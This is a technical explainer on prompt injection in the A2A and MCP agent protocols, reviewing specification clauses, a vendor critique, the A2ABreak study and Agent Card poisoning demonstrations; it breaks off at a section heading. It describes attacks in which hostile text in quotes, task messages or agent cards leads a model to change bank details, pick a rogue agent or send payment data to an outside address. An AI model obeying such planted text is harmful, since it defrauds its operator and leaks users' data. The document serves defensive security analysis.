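# Prompt injection in agent protocols: what the standards leave to implementers and how to layer defences

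## Agent protocols and prompt injection: the background

An agent protocol is a published standard for how AI agents exchange messages with other agents or with tools. Two in wide use are Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and delegate work to it, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data sources. Prompt injection is text that reaches a language model as data but is written to make the model follow it as an instruction. Both protocols carry text from strangers to models that can act on it. They leave the decision about whether a model should follow instructions in that text to implementers, meaning anyone who builds or runs a client, server or agent that follows the standard.

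### Agents, tools and the two standards

A language model on its own only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model lists the steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at any information it lacks. An agent is a program that carries out the steps for the user. It gives a model a goal and a list of functions it may use. When the model's output contains a tool call (a request to run one of those functions), the program runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another step, and this repeats until the job ends. The model's context is everything it reads along the way: the operator's instructions, the user's request, and the results of earlier calls.

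The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the link between such a program and its tools. Its specification defines hosts as the AI applications that start connections, clients as the connectors inside hosts, and servers as the services that offer tools and data. In an example published with the current version, dated 28 July 2026, a client sends a short message asking a server to run a tool named "search" with the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool's name also travels in a header, so a gateway between the client and server can route or refuse the call without reading the message body. Servers also supply a catalogue of their tools, which goes into the model's context, so an attacker may hide instructions in a tool's description (tool poisoning).

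A2A covers communication between agents, in which a client agent delegates a task and a remote agent carries it out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, and need not share their reasoning, their plans or the workings of their tools. A vendor can thus sell an agent's services without exposing how the agent works, but the client cannot inspect what the remote agent read before it answered. According to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the client sees only a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through.

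Most real systems combine MCP and A2A. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a shop's inventory agent uses MCP to query its stock databases. When something runs low, an order agent uses A2A to place an order with a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent may call its own tools through MCP.

Both standards began at single companies and have since moved to the same foundation. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. In December 2025 it became one of the first projects of the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM had released the Agent Communication Protocol, a standard for the same purpose, a month before Google launched A2A. Blair and Segal (2025) recount in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*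 that the two teams soon saw how closely their approaches matched. IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and Besen and Gutowska, in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, now direct its users to A2A. The first stable A2A specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026, and on 17 August the Agentic AI Foundation announced that A2A would join MCP there (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). More than 150 organisations support A2A, and it is already used in consumer products as well as back-office systems. Huawei, for example, uses it between its phones' built-in assistant and the agents inside apps.

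### One exchange, and where outside text comes in

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that can read its supplier records and place orders, both through MCP. The agent needs a price for a batch of pumps, and a supplier offers an agent that gives quotes. The two agents have never exchanged a message.

The purchasing agent's software starts by fetching the supplier's Agent Card, a JSON file at a fixed location on the supplier's web domain. A registry or a manual setting can also provide the card. Ordinary code can read much of it, such as the addresses at which the agent accepts requests and the kinds of login it takes. Models read the free prose in other fields, which describe the agent and each of its skills and give sample requests. Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy and notes that a routing agent consults the skills field when deciding whether to send an agent any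 work. Text from an outsider with an interest in how the model responds has therefore entered the purchasing agent's context before the work begins.

The login comes next, and it ordinarily adds nothing to the context. The card lists the accepted login schemes. The company obtains a credential by a separate route, and its software attaches that credential to every request for the supplier's server to check. The company's software can also check the server's certificate. If both sides carry out these checks properly, each knows whose system is at the other end.

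The purchasing agent then sends a message requesting a quote. A message has one or more parts, each containing text, the bytes of a file, a link to a file or structured data. This time the company's text enters the context of the supplier's model, and to the supplier, the company is the outsider. The message has the role "user", but in A2A that label only means that the message goes from client to server. A person may not have written or even seen it.

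The supplier's agent replies with a task, A2A's unit of delegated work, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The state is a fixed code that a program can check, but the status may also include a free-text message. In a flight-booking example in the A2A Protocol specification, the remote agent sets the task to "input required" and asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. A client agent can hardly answer such a question without showing it to its model, so status messages are another route for prompt injection. For a simple request, the remote agent may skip the task and send back a single message, which the client's model also reads.

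Finally, the quote arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. The company requested this text and the agent has to read it closely to be useful, so the model cannot treat it as background.

The supplier's agent doesn't reveal how it arrived at the quote. It may have searched a product catalogue or asked a freight company's agent for a shipping price, and wording from either can end up in the artifact. Someone neither company has ever dealt with may therefore have written part of the quote. The login identifies the system that delivered the text, but not who wrote it.

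Structured data reduces these openings but does not eliminate them. The same specification gives an example in which a client asks for a list of IT support tickets and receives a ticket number and description for each. Code can verify that a ticket number has the right form, but the description is a string, and whoever filed the ticket could have typed anything into it. The same limit applies to MCP. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as having well-defined, structured inputs and outputs. That is accurate for a calculator, but a tool that fetches email returns a labelled field containing text written by a stranger.

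### Why a valid message can still be hostile

Suppose the quote contains a price, a delivery date and an instruction to change the supplier's bank account on file. The JSON is correct, the credential is valid and the connection is encrypted. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it will produce a tool call to update the record. The company's next payment will then go to a thief if the agent's login can edit supplier records as well as read them, or if the order form accepts new payment details.

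This can happen because of how language models take in text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with an older attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Many websites used to build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language of databases, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and have the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this problem by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. This solution depends on the engine distinguishing commands from data.

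A language model has no such division. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's quote all reach it as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, the system may do so. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes something the system will later process, without interacting with the system directly.

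Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. This argument about how models work supports the conclusion that such measures offer no guarantee, but not that they achieve little. David C acknowledges that marking outside text makes attacks harder, and warns most strongly against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword.

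Better logins do not help much either, because the trouble starts after the login has succeeded. Google made a similar point about its office software in November 2026, explaining that its older interfaces were meant "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. OAuth is the common standard by which a user grants a program access to an account. A valid token is decent evidence of what a person wanted when that person clicks a button, but when an agent acts after reading forty emails, the token shows only that somebody once gave the agent access. From February 2027 Google will require agents to connect through new channels, including MCP servers with built-in permission checks and human confirmation for sensitive actions.

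Security engineers would call the purchasing agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. For example, a compiler may have permission to write to a company's billing file when its users do not. If a user names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler overwrites it, because nothing in the request shows whose permission applies. Developers can fix this by making the compiler check the user's permissions for any file the user names. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable fix exists inside the model, which cannot reliably distinguish its principal's text from anyone else's. The article therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to a model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary code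 outside the model.

One simple rule for doing so, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger may not edit the company's supplier records, so an agent that has just read a stranger's quote may not edit them either. This rule would stop the theft, but applied strictly it would also stop the purchase, since a stranger may not place orders on the company's account and the company fetches quotes in order to act on them. The company needs the price to influence the order without the sentence about the bank account influencing anything, and much of the difficulty in designing defences comes from that need.

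### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

How far a standard helps depends partly on its use of the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. A2A and MCP both follow RFC 2119, an internet engineering convention that defines these terms. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional. The MCP specification adds that the words have these meanings only in capitals. For example, A2A says that production systems MUST encrypt their connections, clients SHOULD check the server's certificate, and a remote agent MAY answer with a message instead of a task. Two products can therefore both conform to a standard and differ in everything it does not require.

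Even a MUST can be enforced only where somebody can check compliance. Software can check the form of a message. Ghumare reports that under version 1.0, a server that sends a plain message after opening a task immediately triggers an error, whereas the previous version allowed this. Such checks cannot distinguish a quote that merely mentions a bank account from one written to get the account changed, because the difference depends on what the words mean and what the company wanted.

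### Four questions

An implementer needs to find out four things to protect the purchasing agent, or any other agent that reads text from strangers.

1. Who wrote this? The answer calls for provenance, a record of where the sentence about the bank account came from and through whom it passed, beyond the name of the agent that delivered it.
2. May this action run? Something other than the model has to decide whether a change to a supplier's payment details can go ahead, for example a policy engine, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses actions by fixed rules.
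3. Did the user agree? An employee asked for a price on pumps. That request does not cover a new bank account, and the employee may not know that anyone has proposed one.
4. Can it be reconstructed? If the money goes missing, investigators need an audit trail that links the payment to the changed record, the changed record to the tool call, and the tool call to the quote, across the systems of two companies.

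## The A2A 1.0 specification: what it requires, recommends and omits

Section 7 of the A2A Protocol specification covers logins and permissions, and section 13 contains most of the remaining security rules. Section 7 opens by treating agents as "standard enterprise applications" that rely on established web security practices. The rules that follow are fairly strict about who may connect and what a caller may look up, but they barely cover what a model should do with the text it receives.

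Version 1.0.1, a small update, came out in May 2026, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The update does not affect compatibility, because software must ignore the third digit when two agents agree on a version. A working draft limits what an agent may infer when a task pauses for authorisation. Ghumare describes those limits as part of the specification, but AGNTCY labels them as draft text, and they do not appear in 1.0. An implementer who relies on them should check which text the other agent's implementer followed.

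### The clauses by strength

Sorted by strength, the main security clauses of 1.0 come out as follows. "Agent" here means the remote agent, which acts as the server.

| Subject | Required (MUST) | Recommended (SHOULD) | Optional (MAY) | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypt all production traffic | Use modern TLS, preferably 1.3 or later | – | Encryption that hides a message from agents in the middle of a chain |
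| Identity | Agent authenticates every request | Client checks the server's certificate | – | The person or agent on whose behalf the caller acts |
| Authorisation | Check every operation; show callers only what they may see | Document the permission model | Consider skills requested, actions attempted, data policies or OAuth scopes | A common permission model; a field that names the operation requested |
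| Input | Validate all parameters before processing | Limit message and file sizes; reject unexpected media types | – | Any test of what the text means |
| Webhooks (addresses to which an agent sends updates) | Agent sends credentials; client checks them | Agent rejects private network addresses | Agent stops after repeated failures | Proof that the client controls the address |
| Credentials | Treat them as secrets | Rotate them; provide a way to revoke them | – | A maximum lifetime for tokens |
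| Logging | Keep sensitive data out of logs unless necessary and protected | Log login failures, refusals and suspicious requests; keep audit trails for sensitive operations | – | A record format that two companies share |
| Rate limits | – | Limit all operations | Vary limits by operation or user | Any figure |
| Agent Cards | Publish one | Client verifies a signature before trusting a card | Sign the card | Proof that the agent has the skills it lists |

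The specification's wording is sometimes inconsistent. In one section, a client MUST confirm that a webhook update refers to a task it expects, but in section 13 the same check is a SHOULD. A cautious implementer will treat the check as mandatory.

Most of the MUSTs apply to the remote agent, so in the purchasing example they mainly protect the supplier. The supplier's agent must authenticate the company on every request and must not show it another customer's tasks. A hostile quote would put the company at risk, but the company's software has far less to do. It should check the supplier's certificate and a signature on the card, and it must verify that any webhook update is genuine. Neither section contains a rule about what a client may do with an artifact after reading it.

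The specification requires agents to validate all input parameters. Its examples of invalid input are a malformed task identifier, a message with no parts and an unsupported content type. In a worked example, a server refuses a request for 150 results per page because the maximum is 100. These checks prevent crashes and some kinds of abuse, but the quote with the bank-account instruction would pass them all.

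A server must run its authorisation checks before any database query that could reveal that a resource exists, and it must not tell callers about resources they have no right to see. Each agent's owner defines the permission model, which can be based on users, roles, projects, customer organisations or anything else that suits the agent's work. One supplier might let every login from a customer's company see all that company's quotes, while another might show each quote only to the login that requested it. Both models conform to the specification, and a client can tell which one a supplier uses only if the supplier has followed the recommendation to document it.

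An A2A message, unlike an MCP tool call, has no field that names the skill or operation the client wants. As AGNTCY points out, the receiving agent has to infer this from the free text. An Agent Card can list the permissions each skill needs, but because a request doesn't name a skill, a gateway between the two companies can't use ordinary code to check the request against that list and decide whether it may proceed.

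A2A allows extensions that add structured data to messages, and AGNTCY sketches one in which the client declares its intended operation. Nobody has registered such an extension yet. Because the client may be hostile or confused, its declaration could narrow what it may do but must never widen it, and the remote agent would still have to check the work it actually carries out. These limits fit A2A's existing guidance that an extension must not offer a way around an agent's main security controls.

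### Whether the text mentions prompt injection

The specification does not name prompt injection. Its closest requirement is that implementations MUST sanitise "user-provided content" to prevent "injection attacks". This appears in section 14, in a form for registering A2A's media type, the label that tells software what kind of content a message holds.

This is a weak basis for a defence. The form doesn't define the attacks, and the media type belongs to only one of the three standard ways of carrying A2A messages. "User-provided" is also an odd description of an artifact that a remote agent sends back. More importantly, a developer could arguably comply by escaping the quotation marks that would break a database command, which wouldn't stop an injected instruction written in ordinary prose.

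The project is much more direct in its example code. The introduction to *Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples* warns developers to treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, and everything it sends as untrusted input, including its card, messages, artifacts and task statuses. As an example of prompt injection, it gives a malicious card whose description ends up in a model's prompt. It makes developers responsible for safeguards such as input validation.

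The warning lists the same routes by which the supplier's text reaches the purchasing agent, so the project recognises the problem. But the warning appears in a disclaimer about demonstration code, which has no bearing on whether a product conforms to A2A. Someone who builds from the specification alone could miss it. Its suggested remedy has the same limits as the sanitising rule.

### The claim of "zero defenses"

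The sharpest public criticism of the specification comes from a vendor, grith. Its *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection* lists ten gaps in version 1.0 and presents them as confirmed by Red Hat, Semgrep and three other security or software firms. Red Hat's analysis, *How to enhance Agent2Agent (A2A) security* (Cano Gabarda, 2025), appeared in August 2025, and Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) appeared that December. Version 1.0 was not released until March 2026, so neither could have confirmed anything about it.

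Most of the changes that Ghumare lists between versions 0.3 and 1.0 concern message format: new names for operations and task states, a different way of marking message parts, and a card that can list several addresses. These changes broke older software but did little to the security model. An analysis of an older version may therefore still apply to 1.0, but each gap it reports needs checking against the newer text.

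| Gap that grith lists | What 1.0 contains | Does it hold for 1.0? |
|---|---|---|
| No defence against prompt injection | An undefined duty to prevent "injection attacks" | Yes |
| Card signing is optional | Agents MAY sign; clients SHOULD verify | Yes |
| Clients cannot inspect the remote agent's work | Opaque execution is a guiding principle | Yes, by design |
| Nothing evaluates tool calls before they run | The remote agent MAY consider actions attempted within a task | Yes for the client; the remote agent's owner can add a check |
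| No state for user consent | A task can pause for human approval, but no rule says when it must | Partly |
| Implementers define authorisation | Checks are mandatory, but the permission model is open | Partly |
| No limit on token lifetimes | Advice to rotate credentials and allow revocation | Yes |
| Session smuggling over several turns | Agents can still exchange many messages within a task | Yes, though this is an attack and not a missing rule |
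| Poisoned Agent Cards | Cards still require free-text descriptions | Yes, with the same qualification |
| The roadmap ignores these problems | The roadmap now includes security best practices | Partly out of date |

Some of the ten gaps overlap. From the client's side, opaque execution and the lack of tool-call checks are the same limitation. Session smuggling and poisoned cards are two ways to carry out a prompt injection, which is already the first item on the list.

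The criticism of A2A's authorisation needs the most correction. grith quotes Cano Gabarda as saying that A2A does not define how implementers must perform authorisation. That remains true of the permission model, but 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation and specifies what the results may include. grith also found no mention of prompt injection, consent or standard authorisation in the roadmap. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) does list "security and deployment best practices" as planned work, but that is too vague to show that any particular gap will close.

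The headline "zero" is right if a defence must detect an injected instruction or stop a model from following it, because nothing in 1.0 does either. Mandatory logins and permission checks still reduce the number of strangers who can send an agent text, and they limit what a hijacked client can fetch from a server. They don't protect the purchasing agent when its own supplier, correctly logged in, passes on a malicious instruction from somebody else.

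grith's interest in the question is plain, since the article ends with its product. This is a program that wraps an agent on the customer's own machine and checks its system calls, the requests by which software asks the operating system to read a file, open a connection or start another program. It has 17 filters. If an injected instruction makes the agent read a private login key, a filter for sensitive files should react, and another should react if the agent contacts a suspicious server. These checks run outside the model, where David C recommends putting them, but the article includes no measurements of how many attacks they stop.

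The product would also leave open the gap that the article emphasises most, since the supplier's agent runs on the supplier's machine and would stay as opaque as before. It might also miss the theft in the purchasing example. A request to change a bank account uses the same approved connection to the supplier database as a request to look up an address, so the two may be indistinguishable at the operating-system level. Telling them apart requires a check that interprets the tool call itself.

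### Should a protocol judge content at all?

grith concedes that A2A is a communication protocol and not a layer for enforcing security, and A2A's defenders could build their whole reply on that point. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has carried SQL injection attacks for decades without anyone expecting it to search web forms for database commands. The same text may be harmless to one program and dangerous to another, so the program that uses the text has to deal with it. A2A also has to carry contracts, security reports and discussions of prompt injection, all of which may quote hostile instructions for good reasons.

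If the specification required agents to reject injected instructions, nobody could verify that a product complied, because no reliable test for such instructions exists. A vendor could install a list of forbidden phrases and claim to conform. Buyers might then trust incoming text more than they should.

I would not take the comparison with HTTP much further, though, because A2A does more than deliver text.

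A2A 1.0 defines tasks, conversations, skills and chains of delegation, and it lets an agent pass a request for permission up the chain. Whoever makes the final decision needs to know who started the chain, who owns the conversation and which operation the caller wants. One implementer cannot supply these facts alone, because both sides must agree on where they appear in a message and what they mean. Protocols routinely settle such details, and doing so requires no judgement about content.

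### A2ABreak: an attacker who obeys every rule

In September 2026, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas published *A2ABREAK*, a search for missing mechanisms of this kind. They asked what an attacker could do without breaking any rule in A2A 1.0. They assumed that every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing, which excludes any weakness that an implementer could remove by following the optional advice. The attacker has valid credentials and may be a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain.

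The team used language models to turn the specification into 929 short formal statements. One pass extracted data types and states, and another extracted sentences containing words such as MUST and MAY. Automated checks compared each statement with the original text, and people reviewed the results between stages. Only 283 statements described how an exchange moves from one state to another. The team used these to build a finite-state machine, a map of the possible states and the events that lead from one to the next. The first version had 38 states and 245 transitions. After the team removed duplicates and filled in some missing links, it had 37 states and 76 transitions.

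They then searched the map for places where a check seemed to be missing. They define a vulnerability as a triple (π, ρ, φ), where π is a path through the map that rule-abiding parties can follow, ρ is a security goal that the specification states and the path violates, and φ is the missing mechanism that makes the violation possible. They rejected a candidate if any rule, even an optional one, blocked the path.

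Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack, and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15).

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%. This recall can only mean that the automated check kept every real weakness among its own candidates. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's weaknesses, so how many the method missed is unknown.

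Other tests of the map's reliability gave mixed results. On 14 protocols with known state machines, the method recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions, with a model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. It also produced 804 transitions in total, far more than the reference diagrams contain. The team attributes the excess to behaviour that the method records and the diagrams leave out. Whatever the reason, a path on the map is not enough to establish a weakness, so the findings depend heavily on the check against the specification's text. The map does seem to help. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, but none survived the check, and existing rules ruled out most of them.

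The team tested three findings on formal models, not working agents, using software to search for a sequence of steps that broke the security goal. For each finding, the software found such a sequence with A2A's existing protections in place, but found none once the team added its proposed fix. This is good evidence that the specification allows the attacks, but it does not show how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

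### Cross-client context injection

A2A groups related tasks and messages under a context identifier, so that an agent can remember a conversation. Suppose the supplier's agent keeps its dealings with the purchasing company under one identifier, including a negotiated discount and a note that the company has approved a certain type of pump. A rival firm is also a customer, with its own valid login, and has learned the identifier.

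The rival sends a message that includes the company's context identifier but no task identifier. The specification lets clients start a new task in an existing context this way. It also requires the server to reject a message whose task and context do not match, but that rule does not apply here because the message names no task. The server creates a task for the rival inside the company's conversation. The server's model reads the conversation history before answering, and the answer may reveal the discount.

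The rival's message can also affect the company, because it is now part of the history that the model will read when the company next asks for a quote. If the message contains an instruction, the rival has placed a prompt injection in a conversation between two other parties. Checking the company's own messages would not reveal the injection.

Lotfi and colleagues trace this to a difference between tasks and contexts. A server must check that a caller has access to a task, and Ghumare writes that having the task ID should not be enough. Lotfi's team found no matching rule for contexts, which have no owner field. They propose that servers tie each context to the client that created it and reject anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

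The extent of this gap is debatable. Section 13 requires servers to limit access to "tasks and other resources", and a conversation history is arguably a resource, so a careful implementer might already check access to contexts and regard the check as mandatory. But the list of operations that follows mentions only tasks and their notifications, so another implementer could reasonably read the rule more narrowly. The attacker also needs the identifier, which is hard to guess if the server generates it at random, and the server must use that identifier to select its model's history. These conditions make the attack harder, but leaving out an ownership check is still unsafe because identifiers can leak through logs or a partner's system.

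### Multi-hop identity loss

A login in A2A identifies only the immediate caller. This is enough when two agents deal with each other directly, but not when one agent passes work to another. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for a delivered price. The purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent, which asks a freight company's agent. The freight agent sees the supplier's login, but the protocol doesn't provide it with the identity of the employee or the purchasing company.

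Now suppose the freight agent needs access to a delivery account and pauses its task to ask for authorisation. The request travels back through the supplier's agent to the purchasing agent and then to the employee. It has no field to identify the agent that originated it, the person it concerns or the agents that relayed it, so it appears to the employee to come from the purchasing agent, which the employee trusts. The protocol gives the service that issues the credential no better information.

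An attacker who controls the supplier's agent can change the explanation that accompanies such a request before passing it on, because the explanation is free text. The attacker can also keep any credential that passes through the agent and reuse it later. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original requester and the chain, together with credentials that work only for the agent that needs them.

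Credential theft is the less certain part of this finding. A2A already tells agents to receive credentials through a separate channel unless they have agreed otherwise, so a credential need not pass through the supplier's agent. If it does, the specification recommends tying it to the agent that asked for it. The authors reply that this advice is hard to follow when the protocol does not identify that agent. The loss of identity is harder to dispute, and it matters for prompt injection even if no credential is stolen. A policy engine cannot apply different rules to requests from the employee and from a stranger if both arrive under the supplier's login.

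### What the other findings mean for prompt injection

Lotfi and colleagues describe a third finding in detail, about agents that advertise skills they do not have, and list the other eight by name, stage and clause. They classify all 11 by conventional security categories such as spoofing and tampering. Sorting them by their connection to prompt injection gives a different picture:

| Weakness | What the protocol lacks | Connection to prompt injection |
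|---|---|---|
| Cross-client context injection | An owner for each conversation | Direct: lets an outsider add text to it |
| Unattested skill claims | Proof that advertised skills are real | Direct: false descriptions can win work from a client's model |
| Gap in trust for card-signing keys | A firm rule on whose keys to trust | Indirect: a false card may pass as genuine |
| Multi-hop identity loss | A record of the original requester | Indirect: hides where a request came from |
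| Authorisation scope amplification | A limit that ties new permissions to the task | Indirect: a misled agent can do more harm |
| Artifact chunk integrity gap | A check that streamed pieces arrive complete and unaltered | Indirect: altered text may reach a model |
| Leakage after revocation | A rule to close open streams when access ends | None |
| Concurrent access race | Protection when a task changes between a check and its use | None |
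| Unverified webhook address | Proof that the client controls the address | None |
| Circular delegation deadlock | A way to notice agents waiting for each other | None |
| No timeout for paused tasks | A deadline | None |

The last five are ordinary protocol flaws. They would cause the same leaks and stoppages in agents without a language model, and fixing them would not make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction.

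Even the first six weaknesses only help an attacker, and a prompt injection requires none of them. The state machine records that a message arrived and what state the task entered next, but not what the message meant, so the quote with the bank-account instruction would appear as a task that finished normally. A future version of A2A could therefore fix all 11 weaknesses and still deliver that quote to the purchasing agent.

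Implementers can deal with context injection before the standard does, because the owner of a remote agent can record who created each context and refuse everyone else access to it. Tracking identity across several hops requires every agent to cooperate, because if one drops the record, the agents after it can't recover it. The team reported both findings to the A2A maintainers, along with the proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with the team on changes to the specification.

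## Poisoned Agent Cards: what a signature proves and what it does not

*Safeguarding AI Agents* (Fu, Chen and colleagues) traces how the text of Agent Cards reaches a model in one of Google's sample host agents. A host agent is a client agent that takes the user's request and chooses which remote agent to send it to. When the sample starts, it fetches the card of every remote agent on its list, joins the cards into one string and inserts it into its model's system prompt. This places text written by the remote agents' suppliers among the operator's own instructions, which developers train models to prioritise. Card poisoning exploits this by putting text in a card to steer the model that reads it.

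### Two demonstrations

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a 2025 test by its SpiderLabs research team, then part of the security firm Trustwave. The team ran a host agent and four dummy remote agents on one machine. One remote agent repeated text, one gave the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue whose card contained a claim that it did everything well and an instruction always to pick it. When the tester asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host's model noted in its reasoning that the currency agent handled such requests directly. It still chose the rogue, citing its "general superiority and priority".

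The attack would suit someone who has broken into a minor agent that normally gets few tasks. Exaggerating the agent's abilities on its card draws in the remaining tasks, along with the data that users send. The compromised agent can also return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. The article reports only one request to one unnamed model, which shows that the attack can work but gives little evidence that it wins all the tasks, as the title claims, or of how often it succeeds.

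*Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by Keysight, which makes network-testing equipment, moves from how a host chooses an agent to how it uses tools. The host's model had five tools, which let it fetch a web page, send data to a web address, delegate a task, list the available tools and run Python code. A remote agent offered hotel bookings, and its card's description contained malicious instructions. The host fetched and stored this card before any user arrived. A user then asked for a room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details.

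The host prompted its model for a plan, giving it the request, all the stored cards and the list of tools. The resulting plan was to send the whole booking, including payment details, to an outside address named in the poisoned card, and then delegate the booking to the hotel agent. The host ran the plan because each step was a well-formed call to an approved tool.

Keysight does not name the model either, and gives no success rate. It sells the attack as a test case in its CyPerf product, where customers choose the model. The attack also depended heavily on a tool that could send any data to any address. Still, because every stored card goes into the prompt, a poisoned card could plausibly cause a leak even when the host gives the job to a different agent.

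A card may not need to contain instructions to influence which agent a model picks. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to pick an agent for 106 flight-booking requests. They duplicated a ticketing agent's card and changed the copy's wording. When one card gave the same description three times, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases on average. The models chose a description with a positive tone over a negative one about 98% of the time, and when two descriptions were closer in tone, they still chose the more positive one 84% of the time. But when an agent's name was padded to three times its length, they chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time.

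Choosing an upbeat description over a negative one can be reasonable, since the negative one may contain a fair warning. Choosing a description because it is repeated is harder to justify, because the repetition added no information. Both models are now old and every request concerned flights, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or other tasks. But a filter that looks for injected instructions would find nothing in such cards.

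Poisoning on the open internet has so far looked more like advertising than theft. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people labelled each card by its text alone, judging 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency-analysis agent and stated, amid ordinary marketing copy, that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The probe did not cover private registries, and a card with harmless text can still belong to a dishonest agent.

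### Signing a card, step by step

A2A provides an optional signature for detecting tampering with an Agent Card. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing and field order. Most of the procedure in section 8.4 of the specification therefore ensures that both sides use the same bytes.

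Take a card for the pump supplier, shortened here to a few fields:

```json
{
  "name": "Pump Quotes",
  "description": "Pumps from 900 euros",
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "extensions": []
  },
  "signatures": []
}
```

1. **Drop default values.** The list of extensions is empty, which is its default, so it goes. The `streaming` field stays, because it is one of the fields for which A2A distinguishes "set to false" from "left out". Required fields such as the name stay even when they are empty.
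2. **Leave out the signatures field.** A signature cannot cover itself.
3. **Put the JSON in canonical form.** The rules come from RFC 8785, a standard for writing JSON in exactly one way. The software sorts the fields alphabetically, removes the spacing and writes numbers and text in a fixed style. The card becomes a single line:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Pumps from 900 euros","name":"Pump Quotes"}
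```

4. **Write a header.** It names the signing algorithm (`alg`) and the key (`kid`, for key identifier). It may also give a web address from which clients can fetch the public key (`jku`).
5. **Sign.** The software encodes the header and the card as plain letters and digits, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key.
6. **Publish.** The encoded header and the signature go into the card's `signatures` field, so the key identifier travels with the card.

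The client extracts the signature and finds the public key that matches the identifier. It repeats the first three steps on the card it received, then checks the signature against the result.

Real keys are far too long to work through by hand, so this example uses small numbers and leaves out the header. The character codes in the canonical line, where a comma counts as 44 and a capital P as 80, add up to 8,447. Dividing that by 55 leaves a remainder of 32, which is the card's fingerprint. The supplier's private key is 27, so its software raises 32 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, 43, as the signature. The client uses the public key, 3, to raise 43 to the third power, then divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 32, which matches the fingerprint it calculated from the card.

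Suppose an attacker changes the 9 in the price to a 1 to make the supplier look cheap. The code for "1" is eight lower than the code for "9", so the client's total is 8,439 and its fingerprint is 24. The signature still gives 32, so the client rejects the card. The attacker would need the private key to make a signature that gives 24.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key or find another text with the same fingerprint. Real signatures use much larger keys and fingerprints of at least 256 bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to do either.

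This exactness also means that a genuine card can fail verification. The specification's detailed rules require keeping certain default values, but its summaries of signing and verification include only the instruction to remove properties with default values. A programmer who follows the summaries literally would remove `"streaming":false` and get different bytes. According to *Card Signing*, a guide to the agent-building framework AG2, switching on a capability flag after a server signs its card invalidates the signature, so AG2 prevents developers from building such a server. On the client side, AG2 gives the same error for an altered card, a wrong key and a forbidden algorithm, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from an attack.

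### Whose key is it?

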